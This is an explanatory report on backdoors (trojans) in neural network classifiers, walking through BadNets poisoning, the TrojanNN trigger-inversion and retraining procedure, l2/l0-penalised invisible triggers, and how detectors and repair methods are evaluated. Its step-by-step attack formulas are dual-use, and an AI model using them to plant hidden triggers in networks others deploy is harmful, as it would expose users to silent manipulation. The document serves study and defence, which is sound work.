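# Neural network trojans built by weight modification and input inversion, and how detectors cope with them

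## What a trojaned network is, and how these attacks differ from BadNets

A neural network trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule inside a trained network. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of road sign or the names of people. The best-known way to plant a trojan is to add altered pictures to the training data. An attacker can also start from a finished network, use its internal numbers, called weights, to find the pattern that activates it most strongly, and then change those weights so that the pattern produces the chosen answer. The inventors of such attacks presented them as hard to detect, but later tests by others have had mixed results.

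### Inside a classifier

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and each layer of the network computes a new list from the one before it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of values from the previous layer. The weights $w_i$ set how strongly each value counts, the biases $b_i$ are constants, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of one neuron. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the answers match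 the labels on a large set of example images.

One neuron and one weight are enough to illustrate a trojan. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax then puts about 94% of the probability on the first class. Now add a neuron that stays at 0 on ordinary pictures and rises to 10 when the trigger is present, and connect it to the third class with a weight of 0.7. When the trigger is added to the picture, the third logit rises from 0 to 7, and the third class gets about 95% of the probability. On ordinary pictures the neuron contributes nothing, so the network is as accurate as before.

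It would be easier for an attacker to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the user normally fixes the number and size of the layers, as Gu and colleagues point out, so the attacker has to train the existing network to detect the trigger as well as do its original task. This can work. In the last layer that extracts visual features in one of their trojaned road-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

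### BadNets, the baseline attack

The attack that Gu and colleagues introduced takes three steps:

1. Pick a random share of the training images.
2. Stamp a patch of the attacker's own choosing on copies of them, and label the copies as the target class, the class the attacker wants.
3. Train the network on the original and the stamped images together.

The network then learns the patch as another feature that predicts a label very reliably. BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the stamped digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Sometimes the network learned the trigger only after the training settings were adjusted,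 which an attacker who runs the training is free to do.

In their road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained networks to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a small yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The networks mislabelled 90% to 94% of the stamped stop signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs hardly moved, from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. In the bomb version, though, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by testing each class separately.

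### What the attacker controls

Attackers differ in how much they control. The weakest control only part of the training data. For example, an attacker might post doctored pictures online, and a developer who gathers images from the web might train on them. The developer then has the poisoned dataset and can search it for stamped images.

Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker. The user sends a description of the network to an outside company, which does all the training and returns the weights. The company may poison the data, change the learning settings or set weights by hand. The returned network only has to reach the user's required accuracy on images the company has never seen. A poisoned dataset exists in this case too, but the company keeps it.

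BadNets, the standard example of a data-poisoning attack, also edited some weights directly. After finding the neurons that fired on the trigger, it multiplied the weights leading into them by 20, then retrained the later layers on Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The multiplication lowered accuracy on Swedish signs carrying the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

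In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues presented an attack usually called TrojanNN. It needs only a finished model that someone else trained honestly and published. In their example, a company releases a network for self-driving cars. The attacker downloads it, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands by the road, and republishes it. The attacker can read every weight but has none of the images the company used for training or testing. TrojanNN therefore computes both the trigger and a set of substitute training images from the network itself, then retrains some of the layers.

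This leaves the victim with no poisoned dataset to inspect. The attacker never touched the company's training images, and the substitute images stayed on the attacker's machine. The downloaded copy has the same layers as the original but different weights, and as Liu and colleagues stress, nobody can tell a network's purpose by reading its weights. A user who also had the company's original file could at least see that the two differ, but a user with only the altered copy must work from the network and whatever clean images are at hand. That rules out every defence that searches training data for odd examples.

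*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts trojans by what the attacker tampers with: the dataset, the model, individual neurons, the software libraries or the hardware. These categories are useful, but TrojanNN fits more than one because it needs made-up data to change the weights.

### Measuring the attack and the trigger

Two percentages describe how well a trojan works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. If the network assigns 950 of 1,000 test images with the trigger to the target class, the ASR is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the network labels correctly, and an attacker wants the attack to leave it unchanged. Some papers use other names for clean accuracy, such as "functionality" in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks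 on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019).

A network without a trojan still has an ASR above zero if some of the stamped images belong to the target class, because it classifies those images correctly. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, therefore expect such a network to have an ASR of about one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 2.3% on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. They count a trojan as removed when the ASR falls below 1.5 times that level. An evaluator who leaves out images of the target class would expect an ASR closer to zero, so a reported ASR of 9% can mean that the trojan is completely gone under one convention and that some of it remains under the other.

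The attack's success rate also depends on the test images. When Liu and colleagues used a watermark-shaped trigger on their trojaned face-recognition network, the attack succeeded on 59.1% of stamped pictures of people the network was trained to recognize and 100% of stamped pictures of strangers. The unaltered network gave strangers' faces low confidence for any name, so the trigger could presumably change the output more easily for those faces.

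Three further numbers, called norms, describe how large a trigger is, based on how much it changes each pixel. For a grey image, the l0 norm is the number of pixels that change. The l2 norm measures the total energy of the trigger and is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel.

| Change to the four pixels | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
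| 0, 0, 0, 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The trigger in the top row is the smallest by l0 and the largest by the other two measures, while the one in the bottom row is the largest by l0 and the smallest by the others. An attacker who keeps l0 low gets a few conspicuous pixels, while one who keeps l2 low tends to get faint changes across the whole image. Li and colleagues count l0 norms of 1 and 4 for the two triggers BadNets used on digit images, so a small l0 norm is not in itself new. The l2 and l-infinity norms of a trigger are 255 times as large when brightness is measured from 0 to 255 as when it is measured from 0 to 1, but its l0 norm is the same on both scales.

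### Three defensive jobs

Defenders do three different things, and the literature often calls all of them "defence".

A model-level detector classifies a whole network as trojaned or clean. It suits someone who has downloaded a network and has never seen a triggered image.

An input detector examines one image at a time to determine whether it carries a trigger. A developer can run it over the training set before training, if one is available, or place it in front of a working network. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector of this kind, which examines only the image and not the network.

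Repair means changing the weights until the trigger stops working, ideally with little loss of clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues describe mitigation as depending mainly on the result of detection, but many repair methods don't require detection first. In Chai and Chen's set-up, the defender applies the repair without knowing whether the network has a trojan or which class would be the target. The defender still doesn't know afterwards whether the network was trojaned.

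The scores are therefore not comparable. A score of 98% is measured over stamped images for an input detector but over networks for a model-level detector, while a repair method reports how far the ASR fell. A trojan that one of these methods misses may be easy for another to detect or remove.

### What the names in result tables mean

Tables of results label attacks with short codes, and two pairs of codes recur in work on triggers computed from a network.

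Trojan-SQ and Trojan-WM, also written Troj-SQ and Troj-WM, are versions of Liu and colleagues' TrojanNN attack, in which the attacker chooses the outline of the trigger and computes only the pixel values inside it. SQ stands for a square and WM for a watermark that runs across the whole image, not for "weight modification". Both versions change the network's weights, and they differ only in the shape of the trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe the 2018 attack as one that changes a model's parameters without access to the training set. The trigger's shape made a large difference in the original face-recognition experiments. On stamped pictures of familiar people, the square succeeded 86.8% of the time, an Apple logo 95.5% and the watermark 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the watermark's lower rate to pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest value in each small region, so a thin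 pattern spread over the whole picture tends to get lost.

The codes l2-inv and l0-inv refer to attacks from the later paper by Li and colleagues, who kept the idea of computing a trigger that excites chosen neurons and added a penalty on its l2 or l0 norm to make it harder for a person to see. The "inv" probably stands for "invisible", since Zeng and colleagues spell out l2-inv as an "invisible" trigger, though "inversion" would also describe the method.

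### Borrowed triggers

A benchmark result labeled Trojan-WM doesn't necessarily come from the TrojanNN attack. Chai and Chen report results for BadNets, Trojan-SQ, Trojan-WM, l0-inv and l2-inv, but for all five they trained the network on the full training set with triggers stamped on 5% of the images (2,500 of 50,000 for CIFAR-10). They don't describe choosing a neuron in each network and computing a trigger for it, or retraining only part of a finished network. They also use the Trojan-SQ pattern in a different attack, which shifts every stamped image to the next class. They probably took the trigger images from earlier work and planted them using the BadNets method.

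| Attack | Source of the trigger | Images used to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The attacker's own choice | Original training set, part of it stamped |
| TrojanNN, as published | Computed from the network under attack | Substitutes computed from the same network |
| l2-inv and l0-inv, as published | Computed from the network under attack | Original training set, about 5% stamped |
| All of these in Chai and Chen's tests | Apparently a ready-made image | Original training set, 5% stamped |

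The success rates fit this reading. The watermark was the weakest of the three shapes in the 2018 face-recognition tests, but it reached an ASR of 99.96% in a CIFAR-10 network that Chai and Chen trained, where the square reached 99.61%. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. Still, one would expect poisoning the real training data to work better than retraining on substitutes.

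Li and colleagues take a middle position. They derive the trigger from the network under attack, and they write that their attacker does not need the original training data. In their experiments, however, they stamp the trigger on images from the original training set, mix these back in and retrain on the result. An attacker with only a downloaded model would not have that data.

How much borrowing a trigger from an earlier attack matters depends on what the defence does. It hardly matters for an input detector. Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on clean images and images stamped with the trigger, so they needed only the trigger image from the original attacks.

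How a trojan was inserted matters a great deal for model-level detection and repair. TrojanNN leaves the published network's early layers unchanged and mainly alters those between the chosen neuron and the output, whereas training on a poisoned dataset can alter every layer. A detector that inspects weights or activations may find one kind of change and miss the other. If such a detector catches a borrowed Trojan-WM trigger as easily as a BadNets patch, that is good evidence that it can handle a trigger spread over the whole image, but very weak evidence that it would catch a network that someone downloaded, altered and put back online. A failure on a borrowed trigger is equally weak evidence that the detector would miss the original attack.

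## How the TrojanNN attack computes a trigger and retrains the weights

Liu and colleagues published TrojanNN as a Purdue University technical report in 2017 and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2018. Their main example is VGG-Face, a public 38-layer face-recognition network that classifies faces as one of 2,622 people. They altered it so that it labelled faces carrying the trigger as A.J. Buckley.

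### Choosing the pixels and the neuron

The attacker starts with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the input. The ones mark the pixels the trigger may use. The mask fixes the trigger's position and its outline, such as a square or the Apple logo, but not its colours.

The attacker then picks a layer inside the network and one neuron in it, the anchor neuron, for the trigger to excite. Some neurons hardly respond however long the attacker adjusts the pixels. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons have unusually small weights connecting them to the neighbouring layers. To avoid them, they choose the neuron with the largest total of incoming weights, ignoring signs:

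$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to neuron $t$. The score ignores signs because the attacker can also use a large negative weight to raise neuron $t$'s activation, by lowering the value of neuron $j$. A neuron with incoming weights of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 scores 1.8, so it ranks above a neuron with three weights of 0.5, which scores 1.5.

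This rule is crude because it looks back only one layer, which Liu and colleagues say was good enough in practice, and ignores the mask, even though the aim is to find a neuron that the masked pixels can move. To test the rule, they compared neuron 81, which it selected in layer FC6, with neuron 11, which they picked at random. The same search raised neuron 81's value from 0 to 107.06 but left neuron 11's at 0. After retraining, the network built on neuron 81 had an ASR of 91.6% on familiar people and a clean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% and 57.3% for the network built on neuron 11. An unresponsive neuron is clearly a bad choice, but a comparison with one random neuron can't establish that the neuron with the largest total is better than other responsive neurons.

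### Computing the trigger

The next step is input inversion. Write $f_n(x)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $v_n$ for the value the attacker wants it to reach. The cost is the squared gap between the two, summed over the anchor neurons if there are several:

$$C(x) = \sum_n \left(v_n - f_n(x)\right)^2$$

The attacker fills the masked area with random values, sets every other pixel to zero, and repeats this update:

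$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \left( M \circ \frac{\partial C}{\partial x} \right)$$

The gradient $\partial C/\partial x$ measures how fast the cost changes as each pixel changes. Multiplying it entry by entry by the mask $M$ cancels every change outside the trigger, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The loop ends when the cost falls to a chosen threshold or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

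Suppose, for example, that the anchor neuron's value is $2p - q + 4r$ for three pixels $p$, $q$ and $r$. The mask covers only $p$ and $q$, and the target is 10. If $p$ and $q$ start at 0.5 and $r$ at 0, the neuron's value is 0.5 and the cost is $9.5^2 = 90.25$. One step with $\eta = 0.01$ raises $p$ to 0.88 and lowers $q$ to 0.31. The neuron's value rises to 1.45 and the cost falls to about 73. Changing $r$ would reduce the cost most, but the mask holds it at zero.

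The neuron doesn't have to reach its target value. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the attacker aims for 100 and gets 10, which is still far above the 0.1 that the plain logo produced. In the real face network, neuron 81 reached values between 94.89 and 128.77 with three different masks. The search uses a blank background, so the trigger doesn't depend on any particular photograph and the attacker can stamp it on every input.

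### Making substitute training images

The attacker also needs ordinary pictures for retraining, so that the network still recognises everyone else, but has none from the original training set. Liu and colleagues compute a replacement for each class $c$ by minimising

$$C_c(x) = \left(1 - F_c(x)\right)^2$$

where $F_c(x)$ is the network's confidence that $x$ belongs to class $c$. No mask applies here, so every pixel can change. For face recognition, the search starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset. In their illustration the network gives this average face a confidence of 0.1 for the class in question, and the search raises that to 1.0. Most of the resulting pictures look nothing like the person they stand for. (The published pseudocode has the loop continue while the cost is below the threshold, which must be a misprint for "above".)

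Images made this way are full of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network retrained on them might learn the noise as a feature. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth the image after each step. Given a noisy image $x$, they look for an image $y$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(y_{i+1,j}-y_{i,j})^2 + (y_{i,j+1}-y_{i,j})^2}$$

The first part keeps $y$ close to the original. The second part, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much this sum counts. In a single row, pixels of 0, 9, 0, 9 have a total variation of 27, while pixels of 4, 5, 4, 5 have a total variation of 3.

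Smoothing modestly raised the trojaned face network's clean accuracy, from 69.7% to 71.4%. That is a gain of 1.7 points, although the accompanying text gives 2.7. The ASR was 98.5% with smoothing and 98.9% without it, so smoothing did not make the trigger more effective.

### Retraining the later layers

The attacker now has a substitute image $I_c$ for each class and makes a second copy of each with the trigger $T$ stamped on it. The plain copy keeps its label $c$, and the stamped copy gets the label of the target class $A$. Liu and colleagues call the retraining standard and print no cost function for it. With an ordinary classification loss $\ell$, which is large when the network gives the wrong answer, their description amounts to

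$$\min_{\theta} \sum_c \left[ \ell\left(F_\theta(I_c), c\right) + \ell\left(F_\theta(I_c + T), A\right) \right]$$

The weights $\theta$ are only those after the anchor neuron's layer, and they start from their original values.

In the illustration, the trigger raises the anchor neuron's value from 0.1 to 10, and retraining raises the weight connecting it to the target class from 0.5 to 1. The neuron contributes its value multiplied by this weight to the target's score.

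| Network | Trigger | Neuron | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Original | Present | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Retrained | Absent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Retrained | Present | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the weight adds 5 to the target's score when the trigger is present and only 0.05 when it is absent, so the attacker computes the trigger first. If a pattern raised the neuron only to 0.2, the weight would have to be 50 to contribute as much, and the neuron would then add 5 to the target's score on ordinary pictures too.

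The larger weight can still cause mistakes, because some ordinary pictures will raise the anchor neuron above 0.1. Retraining on the plain substitute images corrects for this by lowering the other weights into the target class. In Liu and colleagues' diagram, the other three weights appear to fall from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. If a photograph of someone else puts the anchor neuron at 1 and the other three at 2, the target's score with the original weights is $0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9$. Raising only the anchor neuron's weight would increase the score to 2.4, and the network might mistake this person for the target. Lowering the other weights brings it back to $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. Adding the trigger to the photograph raises the anchor neuron to 10 and the score to 10.9.

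The retrained model may classify genuine pictures of the target less accurately, because recognizing them depends on some of the weights that decreased. Including the substitute image for the target class in retraining should help limit this loss of accuracy.

The diagram simplifies the network by connecting the anchor neuron directly to the output. In the face networks that Liu and colleagues released, the anchor neuron is in FC6 and its signal passes through two more layers of weights, so retraining can spread the change over many connections. Even so, the retrained weights into the target class may look unusual, and some later detectors search the last layer for such weights.

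If the attacker chooses a layer near the input, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. Retraining all the later layers also takes much longer. A layer near the output leaves few weights to retrain. When Liu and colleagues tried several layers of the face and speech networks, intermediate layers gave the best results.

Using more anchor neurons didn't help. With one, the face network had a clean accuracy of 71.7% and an ASR of 86.8%. These fell to 71.5% and 81.3% with two, and to 62.2% and 53.4% with every neuron in the layer, probably because the layer includes neurons whose values the trigger can't change. The smaller speech network had an ASR of 100% in all three cases.

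### Results in five applications

Liu and colleagues attacked five kinds of network. The trigger for the speech network was a short noise that made it classify one spoken number as another. The trigger for a network that classifies whether a sentence is positive was a five-word sequence in a 64-word input. In a driving simulator, the trigger was a roadside billboard, and the retrained network steered slightly to the right whenever the billboard was in view, until the car left the track.

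| Task | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR on original data | ASR on outside data | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0%, 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 87 hours |
| Speech recognition | 99.0%, 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 7.1 hours |
| Age recognition | 55.8%, 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 6.9 hours |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0%, 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.7 hours |
| Driving | Steering error 0.018, 0.018 | Steering error 0.393 | Not tested | 1.7 hours |

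The steering error is the sum of squared differences between the network's wheel position and the correct one, with positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues describe the printed accuracies as those of the original networks, but their more detailed results show that they are those of the trojaned networks. The accuracies before the attack are therefore the trojaned networks' accuracies plus the reported drop in accuracy.

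Computing the substitute faces took Liu and colleagues 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), or about two minutes for each of the 2,622 people. Computing the trigger took only 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218. The total is well over the single day in which they write that the attack can trojan a very complex network, and the slides for their talk give "several days" for this network. They ran everything on a laptop without a graphics processor, so a better-equipped attacker would probably have needed much less time.

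### Size and transparency

Liu and colleagues varied the trigger's size and transparency, and found that the attack on faces worked best when the trigger was easy to see.

| Size | Transparency | Clean accuracy | ASR, familiar people | ASR, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 55.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
| 7% | 0% | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 7% | 30% | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
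| 7% | 50% | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 7% | 70% | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

The size tests appear to use an opaque trigger, since their figures at 7% match those for zero transparency. Shrinking the trigger hurt clean accuracy more than it hurt results on strangers' faces. With a trigger covering 4% of the image, clean accuracy fell by 22.8 points, which a user would notice at once. The drop probably occurred because the small trigger gave the network too little information to tell stamped pictures from plain ones. Making the trigger transparent did not harm clean accuracy, but it made the attack fail on most familiar faces.

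For faces, Liu and colleagues' overview table lists a 95.5% ASR with a 70% transparent trigger, but in their detailed tests such a trigger reached only 36.2%. The 95.5% figure matches their test of the Apple-logo shape, which seems to have used 30% transparency, so the trigger was probably much more visible than the table implies. Some later attacks penalise the trigger's l2 or l0 norm to make it less visible.

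### Designs that failed

Before settling on this method, Liu and colleagues tried several others on the face network, whose original accuracy was 78.0%.

| Design | Clean accuracy | ASR, familiar people |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental learning | 73.5% | 36% |
| Predicted weights, linear | 39% | 80% |
| Predicted weights, quadratic | 1% | 1% |
| Predicted weights, exponential | 64% | 68% |
| Arbitrary logo with enlarged weights | 65% | 64% |
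| Trigger computed from the output node | 78.0% | 18.7% |

Incremental learning extends a network to new data while trying to preserve what it already does. Liu and colleagues trained the network this way on stamped faces from a public collection. It learned to give the target's name to 99% of those faces, but for most of the people it already knew, the old features still outweighed the trigger. The method changes the weights only slightly, which was not enough to override a strong existing answer. The substitute images let the attacker make larger changes while checking that the network still recognises everyone.

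In the second design, the attacker has a small part of the training data. Liu and colleagues trained clean and trojaned networks on subsets of increasing size, fitted a curve to how the weights changed, and extended the curve to predict the weights that the full dataset would have produced. None of the three curves they tried was accurate enough. For the linear curve, their text and table give the two percentages in opposite orders, but the design fails either way. This report uses the table's order, which is more plausible because the text's order would give a badly predicted network higher clean accuracy than the original.

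They also let the attacker choose any logo, then looked for neurons that responded to it on most training images and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. The logo affected many neurons slightly and none strongly, so enough amplification to trigger the target class also disturbed normal answers. An arbitrary logo can still serve as a trigger. BadNets succeeded with hand-chosen patches because the attacker could train the network on real data until it developed neurons that detect the patch. An attacker who edits the weights of existing neurons has to use the detectors already there.

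The last design computes a trigger that directly excites the target's output instead of an internal neuron. The search raised that output to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1, yet the trigger worked on only 18.7% of familiar faces and 39.7% of strangers' faces. With an internal neuron and the same trigger size and transparency, both figures were 100%. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that no layers remain after the output for the attacker to retrain. Another factor may be the blank background used in the search, because a pattern that strongly excites the output on its own can still be outweighed by the features of a real face.

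### Hiding the change and surviving reuse

A user who compares networks on a public test set might reject one that lost three points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this by adding the test set to the retraining data. The trojaned face network then scored 79.6%, 1.6 points above the original, but its ASR on familiar people fell to 67.2%. They did the same with VGG16, a network that classifies everyday objects, and gained 2.7 points with an ASR of 99%. The higher scores come from overfitting, as they acknowledge, and don't mean that either network is better on new pictures.

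Users often adapt a downloaded network to a new task by retraining only its last layers. Liu and colleagues took their trojaned age network and retrained the last two layers to recognise gender. The new network no longer had the attacker's target class, so the trigger could not select the answer, but it still caused errors. Accuracy was 76.2% on normal pictures and 56.0% on ones stamped with the trigger, while the same procedure on a clean network gave 76.7% and 74.8%.

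They also tested whether a user could disable the trigger by degrading every image before it reaches the network. Reducing each colour channel to one bit lowered clean accuracy from 71.75% to 30.4% and raised the ASR from 83.65% to 96.65%. The other method blurred the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Liu and colleagues prepared for this by retraining the network on blurred pictures with wrong labels, so that blurring would also lower clean accuracy and discourage the user from doing it. They conclude that blurring reduced clean accuracy and the ASR by similar amounts, but a window of four by four pixels lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points and the ASR on familiar people by more than 19, from 86.2% to 66.95%. Even the largest window, eight by eight, left the ASR at 52.1% for familiar people and 98% for strangers.

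### The defence that Liu and colleagues proposed

If retraining biases a network toward one class, more of its errors should fall in that class. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting the images a network misclassifies and counting how many received each label. The original face network's errors were spread almost evenly across the labels, but in the trojaned network, label 14, the target class, appeared noticeably more often than the others.

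A face network that is right 75.4% of the time makes about 2,460 mistakes on 10,000 photographs. Spread over 2,622 people, that is less than one wrong answer per name, so even 30 mistakes with the same name would be conspicuous. But a test that looks for such an excess depends on which pictures the mistakes come from, and Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they included stamped pictures. Stamped pictures would automatically make the target class stand out, but a defender who has never seen the trigger doesn't have any. On clean pictures, the lower weights from the retraining step tend to reduce the excess that the defender is looking for. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in their other trojaned networks, but no threshold, detection rate or rate of false alarms, so their proposal is best treated as an idea with one illustration. In a doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and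 Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu later turned to stimulating individual neurons and measuring how the output changes.

### How benchmarks use the attack now

The experiments date from 2017 and early 2018, and the code that Liu and colleagues released needs Python 2.7 and two deep-learning libraries of that period, Caffe and Theano. The attack is still a common test case, but researchers may now run it from a shared collection of attacks, such as *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *BackdoorBench* classes TrojanNN among the attacks in which the attacker controls training, and its software for this class starts with clean samples and a network architecture. In the 2018 attack, the attacker started with trained weights and no clean samples from the original dataset. A TrojanNN network from this collection may therefore have learned from real images instead of computed substitutes.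 *BackdoorBench* also lists the trigger as local, meaning confined to part of the image, which fits the square and the logo but not the watermark.

Attack names in recent tables can be even less specific. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares repair methods on BadNets, Blend and an attack labelled only "Trojan", which had an ASR of 100% before repair in one set of tests. This is probably TrojanNN, but the label does not show how the trojan got into the network.

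Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, ran TrojanNN and seven other attacks with BackdoorBench's default settings on four image datasets. For each attack and dataset, they made ten trojaned networks and compared them with ten clean ones. Their detector, MIST, requires a trusted earlier version of the network. It measures how far the distribution of values in one layer has shifted since that version, and raises an alarm if the shift doesn't fit what clean updates usually cause. Of the eight attacks, MIST was most accurate on TrojanNN, averaging 99%. Three older detectors that don't use an earlier version averaged between 71% and 75% on TrojanNN, where guessing would score 50%.

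MIST's result may not apply to the attack as Liu and colleagues ran it. Pasini and colleagues take their measurements in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that scans the image for local patterns. In the 2018 face networks, that layer comes before FC6, so retraining did not change it. On CIFAR-10, Pasini and colleagues found larger shifts in that layer after TrojanNN than after clean updates, so their version of the attack changed weights that the original face attack would not have changed.

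## How l2 and l0 penalties make the inverted trigger less visible

TrojanNN worked best with a trigger that was easy to see. In their l2-inv and l0-inv attacks, Li and colleagues penalise the size of the trigger to make it less visible. This makes it harder for the attack to succeed, because a faint patch is harder for a network to learn than one that contrasts sharply with its surroundings.

### What the attacker minimises

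In an early draft of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote the attacker's ideal problem as a search on two levels:

$$\min_p \; L(p, h^*) \quad \text{where} \quad h^* = \arg\min_h \; \mathcal{L}(h;\, D \cup D_p)$$

Here $p$ is the trigger, $D$ is the original training set, and $D_p$ is a set of stamped images labelled as the target class. The inner search trains a network $h$ on both sets. The outer search looks for the trigger that makes the trained network best at labelling clean images correctly and assigning stamped ones to the target class. Because changing the trigger also changes the trained network, computing the exact gradient requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. The attack was tested mainly on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with about 11 million weights, so this matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries.

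The procedure that they go on to describe avoids this calculation. It computes the trigger on the clean network, before any retraining, by minimising

$$\theta \,\lVert A_I(\alpha) - c\,A_I(\alpha_0) \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_p$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the trigger, $\alpha_0$ is the random noise the search starts from, and $A_I$ gives the activations of the anchor neurons. The first term measures how far their activations are from $c$ times their starting values. Li and colleagues found that $c = 10$ works well, which gives a neuron that starts at 0.3 a target of 3. The noise must already excite the neuron a little, because a neuron that starts at 0 would have a target of 0. The second term is the norm of the trigger, with $p$ equal to 2, 0 or infinity, and $\theta$ and $\lambda$ weight the two terms. There is no mask, so the trigger can use the whole image.

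In TrojanNN, Liu and colleagues chose the anchor neuron from an intermediate layer by its incoming weights. Li and colleagues instead choose it from the second-to-last layer by its outgoing weights. The last layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$ to produce the class scores, and the column of $W$ for the target class contains each neuron's weight in that class's score. The anchor is the neuron with the largest weight in this column.

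The sign of a neuron's weight matters here, unlike in the TrojanNN rule. Activations in this layer of ResNet-18 are never negative, so a neuron with a negative weight into the target class can only lower that class's score. If three neurons have weights of 0.1, −0.6 and 0.4, the attacker picks the third. Raising its activation from 0.3 to 3 adds 1.08 to the target's score, even in the unmodified network. The attacker could use several anchor neurons, but raising all their activations at once is hard, and Li and colleagues found that one was enough.

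### Four pixels and three norms

The choice of norm determines what the trigger looks like. Suppose the anchor neuron's value is $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the changes to four pixels, and this value must reach 12. Many triggers achieve this, and minimising each norm selects a different one.

| Norm to minimise | Best trigger | Its l0 | Its l2 | Its l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
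| l2 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.46 | 3 |
| l0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| l-infinity | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The l2 norm squares each change, so it penalizes several small changes less than one big one. The trigger with the smallest l2 norm changes every pixel in proportion to its weight. The l0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes, so the attacker changes only one. Changing only the second pixel, by 12, would also give an l0 norm of 1, but the first pixel needs the smallest change. The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so once one pixel has changed by 2, the attacker can change the others by 2 without increasing the norm.

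The l2 and l0 triggers should therefore be hard for different detectors to find. A method that searches for a small patch has a good chance of finding the few bright dots of an l0 trigger but may miss the faint changes that an l2 trigger spreads across the image. A method that measures slight changes over the whole image may find the l2 trigger but miss the l0 trigger.

### Raising the neuron, then fading the trigger

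Minimising the sum with fixed $\theta$ and $\lambda$ can easily fail to give the attacker a trigger of the desired strength. In the four-pixel example, each unit of l2 norm can raise the neuron's value by up to 3.46. Adding a unit therefore reduces the first term by up to $3.46\,\theta$ and increases the second by $\lambda$. The sum is smallest with the full trigger if $\lambda$ is less than $3.46\,\theta$, and with no trigger if $\lambda$ is greater. Real networks are not linear, so the switch is less abrupt, but the attacker still needs more control over the trigger's strength.

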